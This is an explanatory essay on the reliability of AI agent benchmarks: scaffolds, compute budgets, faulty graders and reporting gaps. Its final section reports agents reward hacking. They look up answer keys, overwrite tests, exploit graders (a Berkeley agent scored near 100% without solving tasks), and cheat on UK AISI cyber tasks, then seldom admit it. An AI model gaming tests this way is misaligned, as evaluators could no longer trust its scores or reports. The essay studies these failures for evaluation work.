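The lower score comes from the Standard harness, a scaffold that gives every developer's models the same minimal interface. Between actions, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The higher score comes from the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features that OpenAI designed for its models. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and it summarises long conversations, which is known as compaction. ARC Prize tested both at six levels of reasoning effort (costs here are rounded to the nearest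 thousand dollars):

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

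Changing the scaffold adds about 80 points at low reasoning effort but only 36 at the highest effort. Part of the reason is that scores in the Provider Adapter harness are all close to 100% and have little room to vary. ARC Prize's testing policy says it runs each test once, so differences of a point or two between those scores could be noise, but the gap between the two harnesses is much too large to be noise.

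OpenAI had objected to the Standard approach before Astra's release. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official scaffold discarded the reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every action, so the model had to work out the game again at every turn. The scaffold also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. With reasoning retained and compaction enabled, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about one sixth as much output. OpenAI argues that testers should use these settings because they match how people use its models in ChatGPT and Codex.

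ARC Prize's co-founder François Chollet accepted part of this argument. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out scaffolds built for the benchmark but allows general-purpose settings that any customer can use, if the settings and costs are clearly reported. ARC Prize now publishes scores from both its Standard harness, which it uses to compare developers' models, and its Provider Adapter harness, which it uses to see how well a model performs with its developer's own features.

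OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported the 99.9% and claimed that the model "saturates" the benchmark. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article on the technology news site TNW, objects that an assembled system achieved the 99.9%, whereas OpenAI sells a model. It adds that news reports, including TNW's own, wrongly compared the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% in the Standard harness. The comparable figure for Astra is 62.7%.

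TNW's objection also applies to the 62.7% figure, because the Standard harness is itself a scaffold and withholds a form of memory that OpenAI trains its models to use, so neither figure describes the model alone. Astra leads GPT-5.6 Sol by 55 points in the Standard harness and by about 60 when both models keep their reasoning, though the second comparison uses public games for Sol and unpublished ones for Astra.

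The choice of scaffold matters more for claims that Astra has mastered the benchmark. Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, but only the Provider Adapter harness produced this result. TNW also reports, in a single sentence, that Claude Opus 5 went from 30.2% to clearing every level with a scaffold built by Nvidia. If that is right, Astra's lead of more than 30 points over Opus 5 in the Standard harness could disappear once both models have scaffolds that suit them.

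### Testing several models in several scaffolds

To find interactions between model and scaffold, testers have to run several models in several scaffolds, and few had done so before 2025. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) chose nine models and nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. Earlier work had tested four or more of those models in the same scaffold on only two of the benchmarks. HAL runs all the models and benchmarks through one evaluation harness that records every call to the model and its cost. The first release covered 21,730 runs and cost about $40,000 in total.

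More reasoning effort lowered accuracy in most of HAL's runs, so a tester can't assume that the most expensive setting gives the highest accuracy. On ScienceAgentBench, a test of data analysis, GPT-5 scored 30% and o4-mini scored 27% at about a fifth of the cost. Many users would choose the cheaper model even if the three-point difference is real.

HAL is better at comparing models than at measuring interactions, because it lists only one or two scaffolds for each benchmark. Scaffolds can also fail silently, which makes the model look weaker than it is. Kapoor and colleagues had to repair some before testing, and found that some providers replace a model with another version under the same name without telling users. (HAL's saved logs also revealed shortcuts and harmful actions that the scores had hidden.)

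Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, provide a closer look at one benchmark. CORE-Bench asks agents to reproduce published scientific results from the original code and data. The researchers corrected the benchmark and ran three models in three scaffolds each on its 39 tasks:

| Model | Developer's own scaffold | OpenCode | CORE-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.7% | 82.1% | 82.1% |
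| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.3% | 82.1% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.4% | 84.6% | 51.3% |

GPT-5.4 beats Opus 4.6 by one task in OpenCode but loses to it by 49 points in CORE-Agent. A one-task lead is too small to establish that the ranking reverses, but the gap between the two models depends heavily on the scaffold. GPT-5.4 used high reasoning effort in OpenCode and medium in CORE-Agent. This probably explains little of the change in the gap, because the same difference in effort made a difference of only one task in Codex CLI, the scaffold from GPT-5.4's developer.

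Judging by the logs, CORE-Agent seems to have lowered GPT-5.4's score by leading it to use less reliable methods. GPT-5.4 read its answer from an image of a figure in 56% of cases in CORE-Agent, but in only 1% in Codex CLI. Across the models, reading an image worked 93% of the time after the original code had run cleanly, but only about half the time when the agent had given up on the code. Agents in CORE-Agent were also more likely to rewrite a broken program from scratch, which succeeded 68% of the time, compared with 95% for targeted repairs. The gap was about as large on the 26 tasks where the researchers saw both approaches, so it probably didn't arise just because agents rewrote the hardest programs.

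Agents can also get equal scores while solving different tasks. Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in both OpenCode and CORE-Agent, but the results differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. Nadgir and colleagues infer from this that scaffolds change which tasks a model can solve. But chance could explain much of the difference, because each combination of model and scaffold ran only once. If an agent had an 82% chance of success on every task, two runs in the same scaffold would differ on about 11 tasks. Nadgir and colleagues also find that choosing the best of the three scaffolds for each task would give Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 perfect scores. Chance could explain some of this too, since taking the best of three attempts in a single scaffold would also raise the score.

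#### Agents' confidence in their own answers

To benefit from several scaffolds, a user has to know which answer to trust. Nadgir and colleagues tested whether agents could help by asking five GPT models in Codex CLI, after each run, how confident they were. The agents succeeded in 93% of runs but reported an average confidence of 32.1%. Their confidence fell as more of their commands failed, though failed commands didn't predict failed tasks. None of the five did better than random guessing at telling its successes from its failures. This last result is uncertain because failures were so rare, but it gives users no reason to rely on the agents' confidence.

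The agents Wiedmann and colleagues tested had the opposite fault and overestimated their scores on average. Detailed task instructions made the estimates much more accurate. An agent's confidence therefore also depends on its configuration, so a correction that works for one agent could make another's estimates worse.

### Tokens, time and money

Testers set a limit on the tokens, time or money an agent can use in each run. An agent that reaches the limit fails, even if it was close to a solution.

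McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured what these limits conceal. The researchers, most of them at UK AISI, ran six models from OpenAI and Anthropic in one scaffold, with budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens per run. For each budget t they calculated

S(t) = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[run i has submitted a correct answer within t tokens]

where N is the number of runs. (HealthBench gives partial credit, so each of its runs counts as zero until it reaches its highest score, and as that score from then on.) The table shows how much the average score rose between the usual budget and the largest one:

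| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (terminal tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
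| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems. The gains on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro are small partly because their usual budgets were already high. All six models were still improving on TerminalBench when they reached the largest budget.

These curves can't fall, because an agent could submit up to 999 answers and kept the credit for any correct one. In half the runs, the researchers also told the agent whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, this feedback raised the gain from 8.3 points to 15.5. In the runs without feedback, counting only the first or last answer lowered the success rate on most of the benchmarks. The curves therefore show whether an agent can find the right answer, but a user also needs the agent to recognise it. This may partly explain why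 extra computation looks more helpful here than in HAL, where more reasoning often lowered accuracy.

The effect of a budget also depends on the model. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, stopped improving at smaller budgets than the newer ones, so a test with a small budget would understate the progress between generations. In the study by Wiedmann and colleagues, raising the time limit from 5 to 20 minutes helped small and medium-sized models finish more tasks but lowered the average quality of their results. The largest model improved on both measures. Extra time also helped more when the agent had enough information about the task to use the time well.

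McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models at equal budgets over a wide range and reporting the whole curve of performance against budget. They also found that results depend on how an agent spends its budget. Splitting the tokens among several separate attempts worked best on HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam, where agents only answer questions, and worst on tasks with files and programs that persist between steps.

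The same token budget can cost different amounts with different models. In HAL's price list from September 2025, a million input tokens cost $15 with Claude Opus 4.1 and $0.10 with Gemini 2.0 Flash, a 150-fold difference. In the CORE-Bench study, GPT-5.3-Codex matched the 97.4% that GPT-5.4 scored with high reasoning effort, and cost about 60% less. Dollar limits are also imperfect, because prices change and testers may make exceptions. ARC Prize's testing policy sets a limit of $10,000 per run, but all twelve Astra runs cost more.

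In *AI Agents That Matter* (2024), Kapoor and colleagues had already asked evaluators to account for cost as well as accuracy. A scaffold can raise accuracy by calling the model more often. If Agent B in the previous section could make up to five attempts at each task and tell when a solution worked, its accuracy would rise from 60% to 99%, at up to five times the cost. A table that lists only accuracy would make the version with retries look like a better agent, even though a user could get the same result by rerunning the original.

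### Fixing the scaffold or finding the best one

Evaluators disagree about which scaffold to use. One approach is to run every model in the same scaffold c₀ and compare

score(A, c₀) with score(B, c₀)

Testing models in the same scaffold shows which one does better under those conditions. Epoch AI considers a standard scaffold such as mini-SWE-agent usually good enough for comparing models. It is cheap and easy to repeat, and no developer can gain an advantage by putting more work into its own scaffold. Zhu and colleagues propose a single standard framework for similar reasons.

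The same scaffold can still favour one model over another, as CORE-Agent did with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. A scaffold may also change over time. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that the organisation significantly upgraded its scaffold for that benchmark in February 2026. Models tested before and after the upgrade therefore faced different conditions, even if their scores appear in the same column.

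The alternative is to look for the scaffold that suits each model best and compare

max over c of score(A, c) with max over c of score(B, c)

This tests what each model can do with a good system around it. Epoch AI recommends using leading products such as Claude Code for this purpose. Such tests are especially important for safety, because someone who wants to misuse a model will try scaffolds other than the tester's. But nobody can try every scaffold, so the result is only a lower bound on what a model can do.

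Choosing the best result also inflates scores. Suppose a developer tries ten equally good scaffolds, and each score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The highest of the ten scores will be about 2.3 points too high on average. The developer can correct this by running the chosen scaffold again on new tasks. New tasks would also show whether the developer had tuned the scaffold to the benchmark, a risk that Epoch AI warns about.

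In the invented example at the start of this section, model A beats model B 70% to 65% when each uses its best scaffold, and it also wins when both use scaffold 1. An airline whose systems work only with scaffold 2 should still buy model B, which scores higher there. If the airline's staff will work with the agent, its own test may also have to include them.

Nadgir and colleagues ran a small test of this kind on 20 published papers. Five of the researchers reproduced results from them, sometimes alone and sometimes with GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI. Working alone took 2.1 times as long as working with the agent, which needed no help in 19 of the 25 sessions that used it. Five researchers are too few to show how much other people would benefit, but the experiment measured the time saved, which no benchmark score does.

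### What benchmark papers disclose

Readers can take scaffolds and budgets into account only if researchers report them. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) begins with two reports that gave scores about ten points apart for what seemed to be the same model on SWE-bench Verified. The reports used different scaffolds, and after an afternoon of reading, Moghadasi and Ghaderi still weren't sure which score to cite.

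They then audited eight papers that introduced agent benchmarks and four that introduced static ones. They scored each paper on how fully it identified the benchmark, scaffold and environment, model settings, costs and types of failure. Each item received 0, 0.5 or 1, and the paper's score was the average. The agent papers averaged 0.38 and the static papers 0.66. None of the eight agent papers reported the cost of running the models, and none gave an exact identifier for the software environment, so a reader can't be sure of recreating it.

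The audit covers few papers, and one person scored them all in a single pass. Items that didn't apply to a paper were left out, so the two groups may have been scored against different requirements. Some scores also depended on judgment. The original SWE-bench paper received a zero for its scaffold because it tested models with a simple prompt and no agent loop, but Moghadasi and Ghaderi accept that another auditor might have marked the item as not applicable. The difference between 0.38 and 0.66 is therefore a rough estimate. The finding about missing costs is more reliable, because checking eight papers for a cost figure takes little judgment.

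## Errors in graders and evaluation software

A paper that fully discloses its scaffold, budget and settings can still report a wrong score, because the software that runs and grades the agent may contain mistakes. An agent's grader has to check what the agent did to its environment, not just compare an answer with a label, and it is hard to specify in advance everything that should count as success.

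### What an agent's grader has to check

In the airline example, the customer wants to fly on Saturday instead of Friday. Suppose three Saturday flights have seats at the same price and the customer has no preference. All three bookings are correct, but if the goal state lists only one of them, the grader marks the other two as failures. τ-bench avoids this by using only tasks with one correct outcome, which leaves out the many real requests that have several.

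The agent might also book the right seat but cancel the customer's return flight by mistake. A grader that checks only the Saturday booking would pass this run. The grader therefore also has to check for changes in the parts of the database that the agent should have left alone, while ignoring harmless ones such as a new entry in a search log.

Some results appear only after the agent has stopped. If the airline's payment service takes a day to process refunds, the grader can see at the end of the conversation that the agent requested a refund, but not whether the customer will get it. Casheekar and Tangirala (2026), in *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?*, isolated this problem by replaying fixed tool calls, without a language model, to a service that applied each change either immediately or 25 to 250 milliseconds later. Grading at the end of the run gave the same verdict as waiting for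 the change in all 50 trials without a delay. In all 150 trials with a delay, it recorded failures for changes that later succeeded. These counts follow from the experiment's design, so they show how the error arises but don't measure how often it occurs in real benchmarks.

A late change can also make the next run fail. In all 150 pairs of runs that shared the service, the first run's delayed change overwrote the value that the second run needed, and the second run failed. Giving each run separate storage prevented this every time, as did waiting for the change and then restoring the service. Pass^k treats the k attempts as independent, so it isn't valid for runs that affect each other in this way.

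Casheekar and Tangirala then read the public documentation of ten agent benchmarks. Six of the benchmarks give agents tools, such as browsers and background programs, whose work could continue after the run ends, but their documentation doesn't specify whether that work must finish before grading. τ-bench doesn't have this problem because its tools complete every change before returning a result, though an airline that tested the same agent on its live systems would have it.

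### Four kinds of grader and their mistakes

A false pass is a failed run that the grader accepts, and a false fail is a successful run that it rejects. The table gives invented examples of both for the airline:

| Grader | What it does | Typical false pass | Typical false fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | Run sample cases through a refund program that the agent has repaired | The program works on the samples but miscalculates refunds for tickets bought with points | The tests call a function by a name that the instructions never mentioned |
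| Check of the final state | Compares the booking database with a goal state | The agent does nothing, and the goal state required no change | The agent books an equally good flight that the goal state doesn't list |
| Rule matching | Looks for "refund of $240" in the agent's reply | "You cannot have a refund of $240" | "You will get 240 dollars back" |
| Model judge of the final answer | A language model reads the reply and decides whether it is correct | The reply describes a booking that the agent never made | The judge misreads the fare rules |

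Mistakes of each kind have occurred in real benchmarks. KernelBench, which asks agents to write fast programs for graphics chips, tested them on random numbers but always in arrays of the same shape and memory layout. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that this raised the share of programs counted as correct by about 31 percentage points. For rule matching, *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) gives the example of a rule that looks for the word "Paris" and so accepts "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is". According to *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, a summary by one of the checklist's creators, the model judge that WebArena uses for some of its web-browsing tasks gave the wrong answer when checking whether 45 + 8 is 63.

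Caban also cites a study by Gurram that compared automated graders with two human annotators. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, phrase matching scored 0.05, a GPT-4o-mini judge scored 0.57, and the two annotators scored 0.84 with each other. A panel of three models scored 0.43, lower than the single judge, so adding judges doesn't necessarily help. GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model, and a current one might do better.

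To see how such mistakes change a score, let p be the agent's true success rate, a the share of failed runs that the grader passes, and b the share of successful runs that it fails. Then

reported score = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a

If a grader passes a = 10% of failed attempts and fails b = 20% of successful ones, an agent that truly succeeds 60% of the time scores 52%, and one that succeeds 50% of the time scores 45%. The true gap of 10 points is multiplied by 1 − a − b and shrinks to 7. The gap shrinks by this factor only if the grader's error rates are the same for both agents. If the grader doesn't recognise one agent's answer style, b is higher for that agent, and the ranking can reverse.

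### Tasks an agent can pass by doing nothing

Zhu, Jin and colleagues turned the known problems of agent benchmarks into a 43-item checklist based on two conditions. Task validity means that an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure. Outcome validity means that the grader passes a run if and only if the agent completed the task. The researchers drew up the checklist from 17 widely used benchmarks, examined ten of them in detail and ran experiments to confirm suspected flaws. Seven of the ten had problems with task validity, seven with outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting.

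In 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 6% of its retail tasks, the user requests something the agent should refuse, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The correct final database is then the same as the initial one. An agent that returns empty responses passes all of these tasks, so it scores 38% on the airline test, higher than the 35% scored by an agent built on GPT-4o.

Recognising a forbidden request is part of the job, and a good agent earns those passes, so not every airline score is 38 points too high. But the grader can't distinguish an agent that read the policy and refused from one that crashed before its first action. Suppose an agent passes all 19 of these tasks and 11 of the other 31. Its score is 60%, yet it completed only 35% of the tasks in which it had to change something. Reporting the two groups separately would show this difference.

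Faulty tests can also make agents look worse than they are. OSWorld tests agents that operate a computer, and some of its graders check for particular elements on live websites. Changes to those sites have since broken 13 of the 46 Chrome browser tasks. Zhu, Jin and colleagues report that this lowered the score of one agent, UI-TARS, by 28 percentage points. Since 13 is 28% of 46, the agent would gain that much only if it solved every broken task after repair, so the figure is best read as an upper limit.

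They also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can attack web applications. In one type of attack, the agent makes the database pause and infers its contents from the delay. The grader searched the database log for the command SLEEP, so an agent could pass by including the word anywhere, even if the database never paused. This mistake inflated performance by 32.5 percentage points. Agents could also reach a server directly when they should have had to make the web application contact it. Fixing this lowered success rates by another 10 points.

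Many of the paper's largest figures are scores that a trivial or dishonest agent could get. For example, an agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a coding benchmark, by overwriting the tests. These figures are evidence that a grader is unsound, but a reader can't subtract them from published scores to correct them.

### Faulty tests in SWE-bench

OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove faulty tasks from the original SWE-bench. Three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) re-examines 138 of those problems that OpenAI's o3 had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each one, and another team checked any fault they reported.

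The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one task is to fix a program that draws diagrams of code. Its tests import a function called get_annotation, a name that appears nowhere in the task, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for work that the task didn't mention. One such task describes a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests come from a change that fixed three bugs. The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

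The percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because these were problems that a strong model often failed. The faulty tasks make up about 82 of the benchmark's 500, or 16%. If agents could pass them only by luck, an agent that solved everything else would score about 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. Because o3 consistently solved the other 362 tasks, their tests are less likely to be too strict, but they may be too weak. Zhu, Jin and colleagues cite earlier research in which agents passed 5.2% of the benchmark's tasks without producing a correct solution.

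Tests that reject correct solutions also give an advantage to models that have memorized the original solution. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called edit_only that the task description didn't specify, and the model's reasoning included the fact that the parameter was added in a later version of the software. Contamination of the training data thus let the model pass a faulty test.

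OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. The news site NeuronFeed reports that OpenAI later audited SWE-bench Pro too and estimated that about 30% of its 731 public tasks had serious faults. Both estimates come from a company with an interest in blaming its models' failures on the tests, but outsiders can check the individual examples because the tasks and tests are public.

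### When the software around the grader is wrong

A sensible grading rule doesn't help if the evaluation harness applies it at the wrong time or not at all. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, tested τ-bench's grader like any other software. The grader works out the correct final database by resetting the database and carrying out the reference solution, and it leaves the database in that state. This doesn't affect the benchmark's own software, because the grader records the agent's result before the reset. But Chen's evaluation harness read the database again after the conversation ended, so its database check compared the reference solution with itself and passed even an agent that only said goodbye.

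The fault affected 4,320 recorded conversations by four agents on 30 retail tasks. Chen corrected the results by replaying each agent's tool calls on a clean database, and all 33,402 replayed tool results matched the originals exactly. The overall success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. Individual agents' rates fell by 24 to 34 percentage points, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash dropped from first place to third, behind Qwen3.7-Plus and Qwen3.8-Max, although the top scores in the original table had been too close to identify a leader. Chen doesn't claim that other published τ-bench scores are wrong, since the error required both the grader's leftover changes and a second reading of the database.

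A different fault distorted results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which tested nine models on τ-bench's airline tasks using two scaffolds, the benchmark-specific Tool-Calling and the general-purpose Generalist. On the 41 tasks whose reference solution looks up or changes a record, the Generalist scored 30%, 13 points below Tool-Calling. A reader could easily have concluded that general-purpose agents do much worse on specialised work than agents built for it.

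*Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) traced the gap to ungraded runs. τ-bench grades a run only if the agent hands the customer to a human or the user simulator sends a stop signal. The Generalist often sent a closing message and exited before either happened, and HAL recorded the run as a failure. The grader therefore examined 98% of Tool-Calling's runs but only 51% of the Generalist's. When Liu applied the benchmark's own rule to the ungraded runs, the Generalist's score rose to 43%, and the overall gap disappeared.

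After the correction, the Generalist still trailed for seven of the nine models, compared with eight before, though most of the gaps were now small. Most of its gain came from tasks that an agent can pass by leaving the database unchanged. On tasks that require a change, its score rose only from 28% to 33%. Still, all 23 ungraded runs that Liu newly passed on those tasks contained the required change, so HAL had recorded real successes as failures.

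When the grader examines only a share g of the runs and the evaluation harness stores the rest as failures, a reported score R leaves the true score anywhere in the range

R ≤ true score ≤ R + (1 − g)

For the Generalist, that range was 30% to 79%, far too wide to compare it with anything.

Liu found two other faults in HAL's records. In 70 of the 134 runs with usable logs, the software had counted each call to the model twice, doubling the reported cost. One run listed at $149.98 had cost $74.99. The saved trajectories also mixed the grader's actions with the agent's, because the grader had carried out the reference solution in the agent's environment. The same design had misled Chen. Of 2,334 airline records, 68% included the grader's actions. In 58 of these, the agent had used no tools, but the record contained the complete correct solution.

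Some runs crash or lose their connection before producing a proper result, and evaluators must decide how to count them. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) reports that this happened in about 27% of trials on Terminal-Bench, a test of agents that work in a computer terminal, and excludes those trials from its analysis of agents' mistakes. Counting them as agent failures would lower a 60% success rate on the other trials to about 44% overall. Excluding them can also bias the results, because longer runs have more time to crash, so the remaining runs may be easier than average.

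Liu argues that static tests are less exposed to faults like these, because one function compares the answer with a reference and rarely depends on anything the model did beforehand. Such faults still occur in static tests. When Epoch AI tested GLM-4.6, for example, empty replies from hosting companies counted as wrong answers. But a static test has fewer places where this can happen, and a missing answer is easier to notice than a conversation that looks complete but was never graded.

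### How the faults combine

A single run can suffer from a badly designed task, an unrealistic environment and a faulty grader. Caban proposes a simple model of the combined effect:

V_total ≤ V₁ × V₂ × V₃

Each V runs from 0 to 1. V₁ measures how well the tasks represent the ability of interest, V₂ how closely results with simulated users match results with real ones, and V₃ how well the grader's verdicts agree with an independent human standard. In Caban's invented example, values of 0.70, 0.75 and 0.75 give an overall value of at most 0.39, although none of the three looks terrible. Caban presents the formula as a conceptual bound, not a theorem, and it assumes that the problems are independent.

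Caban estimates V₁ and V₂ for four benchmarks but declines to calculate a total for any of them. τ-bench, OSWorld and SWE-bench each use a fixed rule as the grader. V₃ measures agreement between raters, and a fixed rule has no second rater to disagree with. It gives the same verdict every time, even when the verdict is wrong. WebArena uses a model judge for some tasks, but nobody has published a comparison of that judge with people. Caban argues that it is better to report V₃ as unknown than to invent a number. (The gap is partly one of missing data, since researchers could have people grade a sample of the same runs, as Gurram did for phrase matching.)

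The estimates that Caban does give are also uncertain. Caban gives V₁ as 0.62 for τ-bench's retail tasks, but that value comes from the 38% of airline tasks that an idle agent passes. An idle agent passes 6% of the retail tasks, which would make V₁ 0.94.

Suppose a faulty task affects 10% of runs, an environment failure 5% and a grading error 10%. If the faults are independent, 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.90, or 77%, of runs are free of all three. If no run has more than one fault, 75% are clean, and if the faults overlap as much as possible, 90% are clean. The share of clean runs can therefore be higher than the product. The share of faulty runs also doesn't determine the error in the final score, because false passes and false fails can cancel out. For example, if an agent succeeds on two thirds of runs, and the grader passes 20% of the failures and fails 10% of the successes, the score is exactly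 right even though about 13% of the individual verdicts are wrong.

### Why fixed rules are still worth having

Despite these faults, a test that a computer can run has advantages over judging free text. Anyone can run the same unit tests on the same program and get the same result, provided the software environment hasn't changed, whereas two people may disagree about whether an essay is good. Researchers can also trace a wrong verdict to a particular line of code, fix it and grade the saved runs again. Liu corrected the HAL comparison without running any agents. The code published with the checklist, uiuc-kang-lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist*, includes a fix that stops an idle agent from scoring 38% on τ-bench and another for the 13 broken OSWorld tasks.

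Repairs take time to reach the published results. HAL's maintainers confirmed all three faults within five weeks of Liu's report and added warnings to the leaderboard, but the scores and saved records had not been updated by early November 2026. Regrading old runs can also introduce new errors. On four files from τ²-bench's telephone-support tasks, the benchmark's regrading program failed to detect the original test setup and rebuilt the environment without the user's tools. The scores fell by 59 to 82 points, and the program gave no error message. Even a correct repair can change a ranking. New grading code for τ²-bench's banking tasks moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth.

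Chen measured how well simple checks find such faults. Three of the eight checks have known answers: an agent that does nothing useful must fail, the reference solution must pass, and an accepted alternative spelling of the answer must pass. The other five test whether grading leaves the environment unchanged and gives consistent verdicts. Chen planted 57 faults in the graders for two τ-bench domains and one artificial domain, and the checks caught 54. All three misses involved a grader that suppressed its own internal error. Because Chen wrote the faults, the result doesn't predict how many unknown faults the checks would find. Chen also couldn't apply the checks to a second, independently built benchmark.

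Another easy precaution is to report how many runs received a grade. *From Evidence to Action* (2026), a study of how tool-using agents fail, reports that 2,062 of the 2,073 runs in its additional experiments received one, and it keeps software failures separate from agents' mistakes. Its evaluation harness retries lost connections but never repeats an action with consequences, because a second attempt at a booking might buy a second ticket.

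The table matches these safeguards with the faults they would have exposed:

| Safeguard | Proposed or used by | What it would have caught |
|---|---|---|
| Run an agent that does nothing | Chen | The 38% score on τ-bench's airline tasks |
| Run the reference solution regularly | Zhu, Jin and colleagues; Chen | OSWorld tasks broken by changes to websites |
| Compare the environment before and after grading | Chen | The reference solution left in τ-bench's database |
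| Report the share of runs graded | Liu; *From Evidence to Action* | HAL's ungraded runs, stored as failures |
| Check whether the software counted any model call twice | Liu | HAL's doubled costs |
| Record who took each action | Liu | The grader's actions in agents' trajectories |
| Name the grader's version and publish scores before and after a change | Liu | The 59- to 82-point drops on τ²-bench |
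| List unfinished operations and withhold a final verdict until they finish | Casheekar and Tangirala | Successful changes graded as failures because they arrived late |

Most of these checks take a few lines of code. None would have caught the fault in the SWE-bench task whose tests required a function called get_annotation, because the reference solution uses that name and passes. To find that kind of fault, someone has to write a different correct solution or read the tests closely enough to imagine one. The problem's three reviewers missed it in 2024, and the later audit used at least six.

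## Agents that exploit the test, recognise it or act outside it

Faulty graders distort scores even when an agent is only trying to do its task. An agent can also score highly in a way the test's designers did not intend, which researchers call reward hacking. A static predictor has few ways to do this. It may have memorised an answer or write in a style that a model judge favours, but it can't search for the answer key, edit the tests or get into the computer that holds the results. An agent may be able to do all of these with the tools the tester gave it for the task. Hamin and Edelman, of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), count this among the new methodological challenges of agent evaluations.

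### Looking up answers and altering the score

The simplest exploit is to look up the answer. NIST, the US standards agency that includes CAISI, reports that the evaluation company Scale AI caught models doing this with search tools. When Scale AI blocked access to Hugging Face, which hosts many benchmarks, performance fell by about 15%. *Every Model Cheats* (2026), a study of cheating on cyber tasks, cites a finding that search agents located the answers to about 3% of benchmark questions. Looking up 3% of the answers can add at most 3 percentage points to a score, so the 15% drop probably applies only to questions whose answers were online. Blocking websites doesn't help if the answer is in the task's own files. On SWE-bench Verified, some agents found information about later versions of the code in the project's saved history.

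An agent can also interfere with the grading. In April 2026, a team at the University of California, Berkeley, built an agent to exploit eight well-known agent benchmarks. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that it scored 100% on six of them, about 98% on GAIA and 73% on OSWorld, without solving any tasks. The idle agent that scored 38% on τ-bench's airline tasks had revealed only a missing check, but the Berkeley agent's scores show that most of these benchmarks had no effective defence against deliberate cheating.

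*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) describes BenchJack, a system that uses coding agents to search benchmarks for such weaknesses. BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks. It can also repair the flaws it finds. On four benchmarks without fatal design flaws, it cut the share of tasks that an agent could exploit from nearly 100% to under 10%, and it fully repaired WebArena and OSWorld within three rounds.

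These audits measure how easily an agent could cheat. They don't show that any published score came from cheating, and testers need a different kind of experiment to find out how often agents do cheat.

### How often agents cheat

One way to detect cheating is to make a task impossible, so that an agent can pass only by taking a forbidden shortcut. NIST describes a study by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic in which some leading models cheated on most such tasks, and more capable models generally cheated more. However, this method may wrongly count an agent as cheating if it notices that the tests contradict the instructions, fixes the tests and tells the user, as a careful programmer might.

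Another method is to give agents ordinary tasks with clear rules and examine how they solve them. UK AISI did this with five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on cyber tasks, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. All five tried to cheat, and the rate for GPT-5.4 was 14.1%. When asked afterwards, the models described their shortcuts as wrong less than half the time, as The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports, so questioning them was a poor way to detect cheating. Rates from different studies are hard to compare because studies define cheating differently. *Every Model Cheats*, for example, counts failed attempts and probing of the test's infrastructure, while a study with a narrower definition might count only answers that an agent successfully downloaded.

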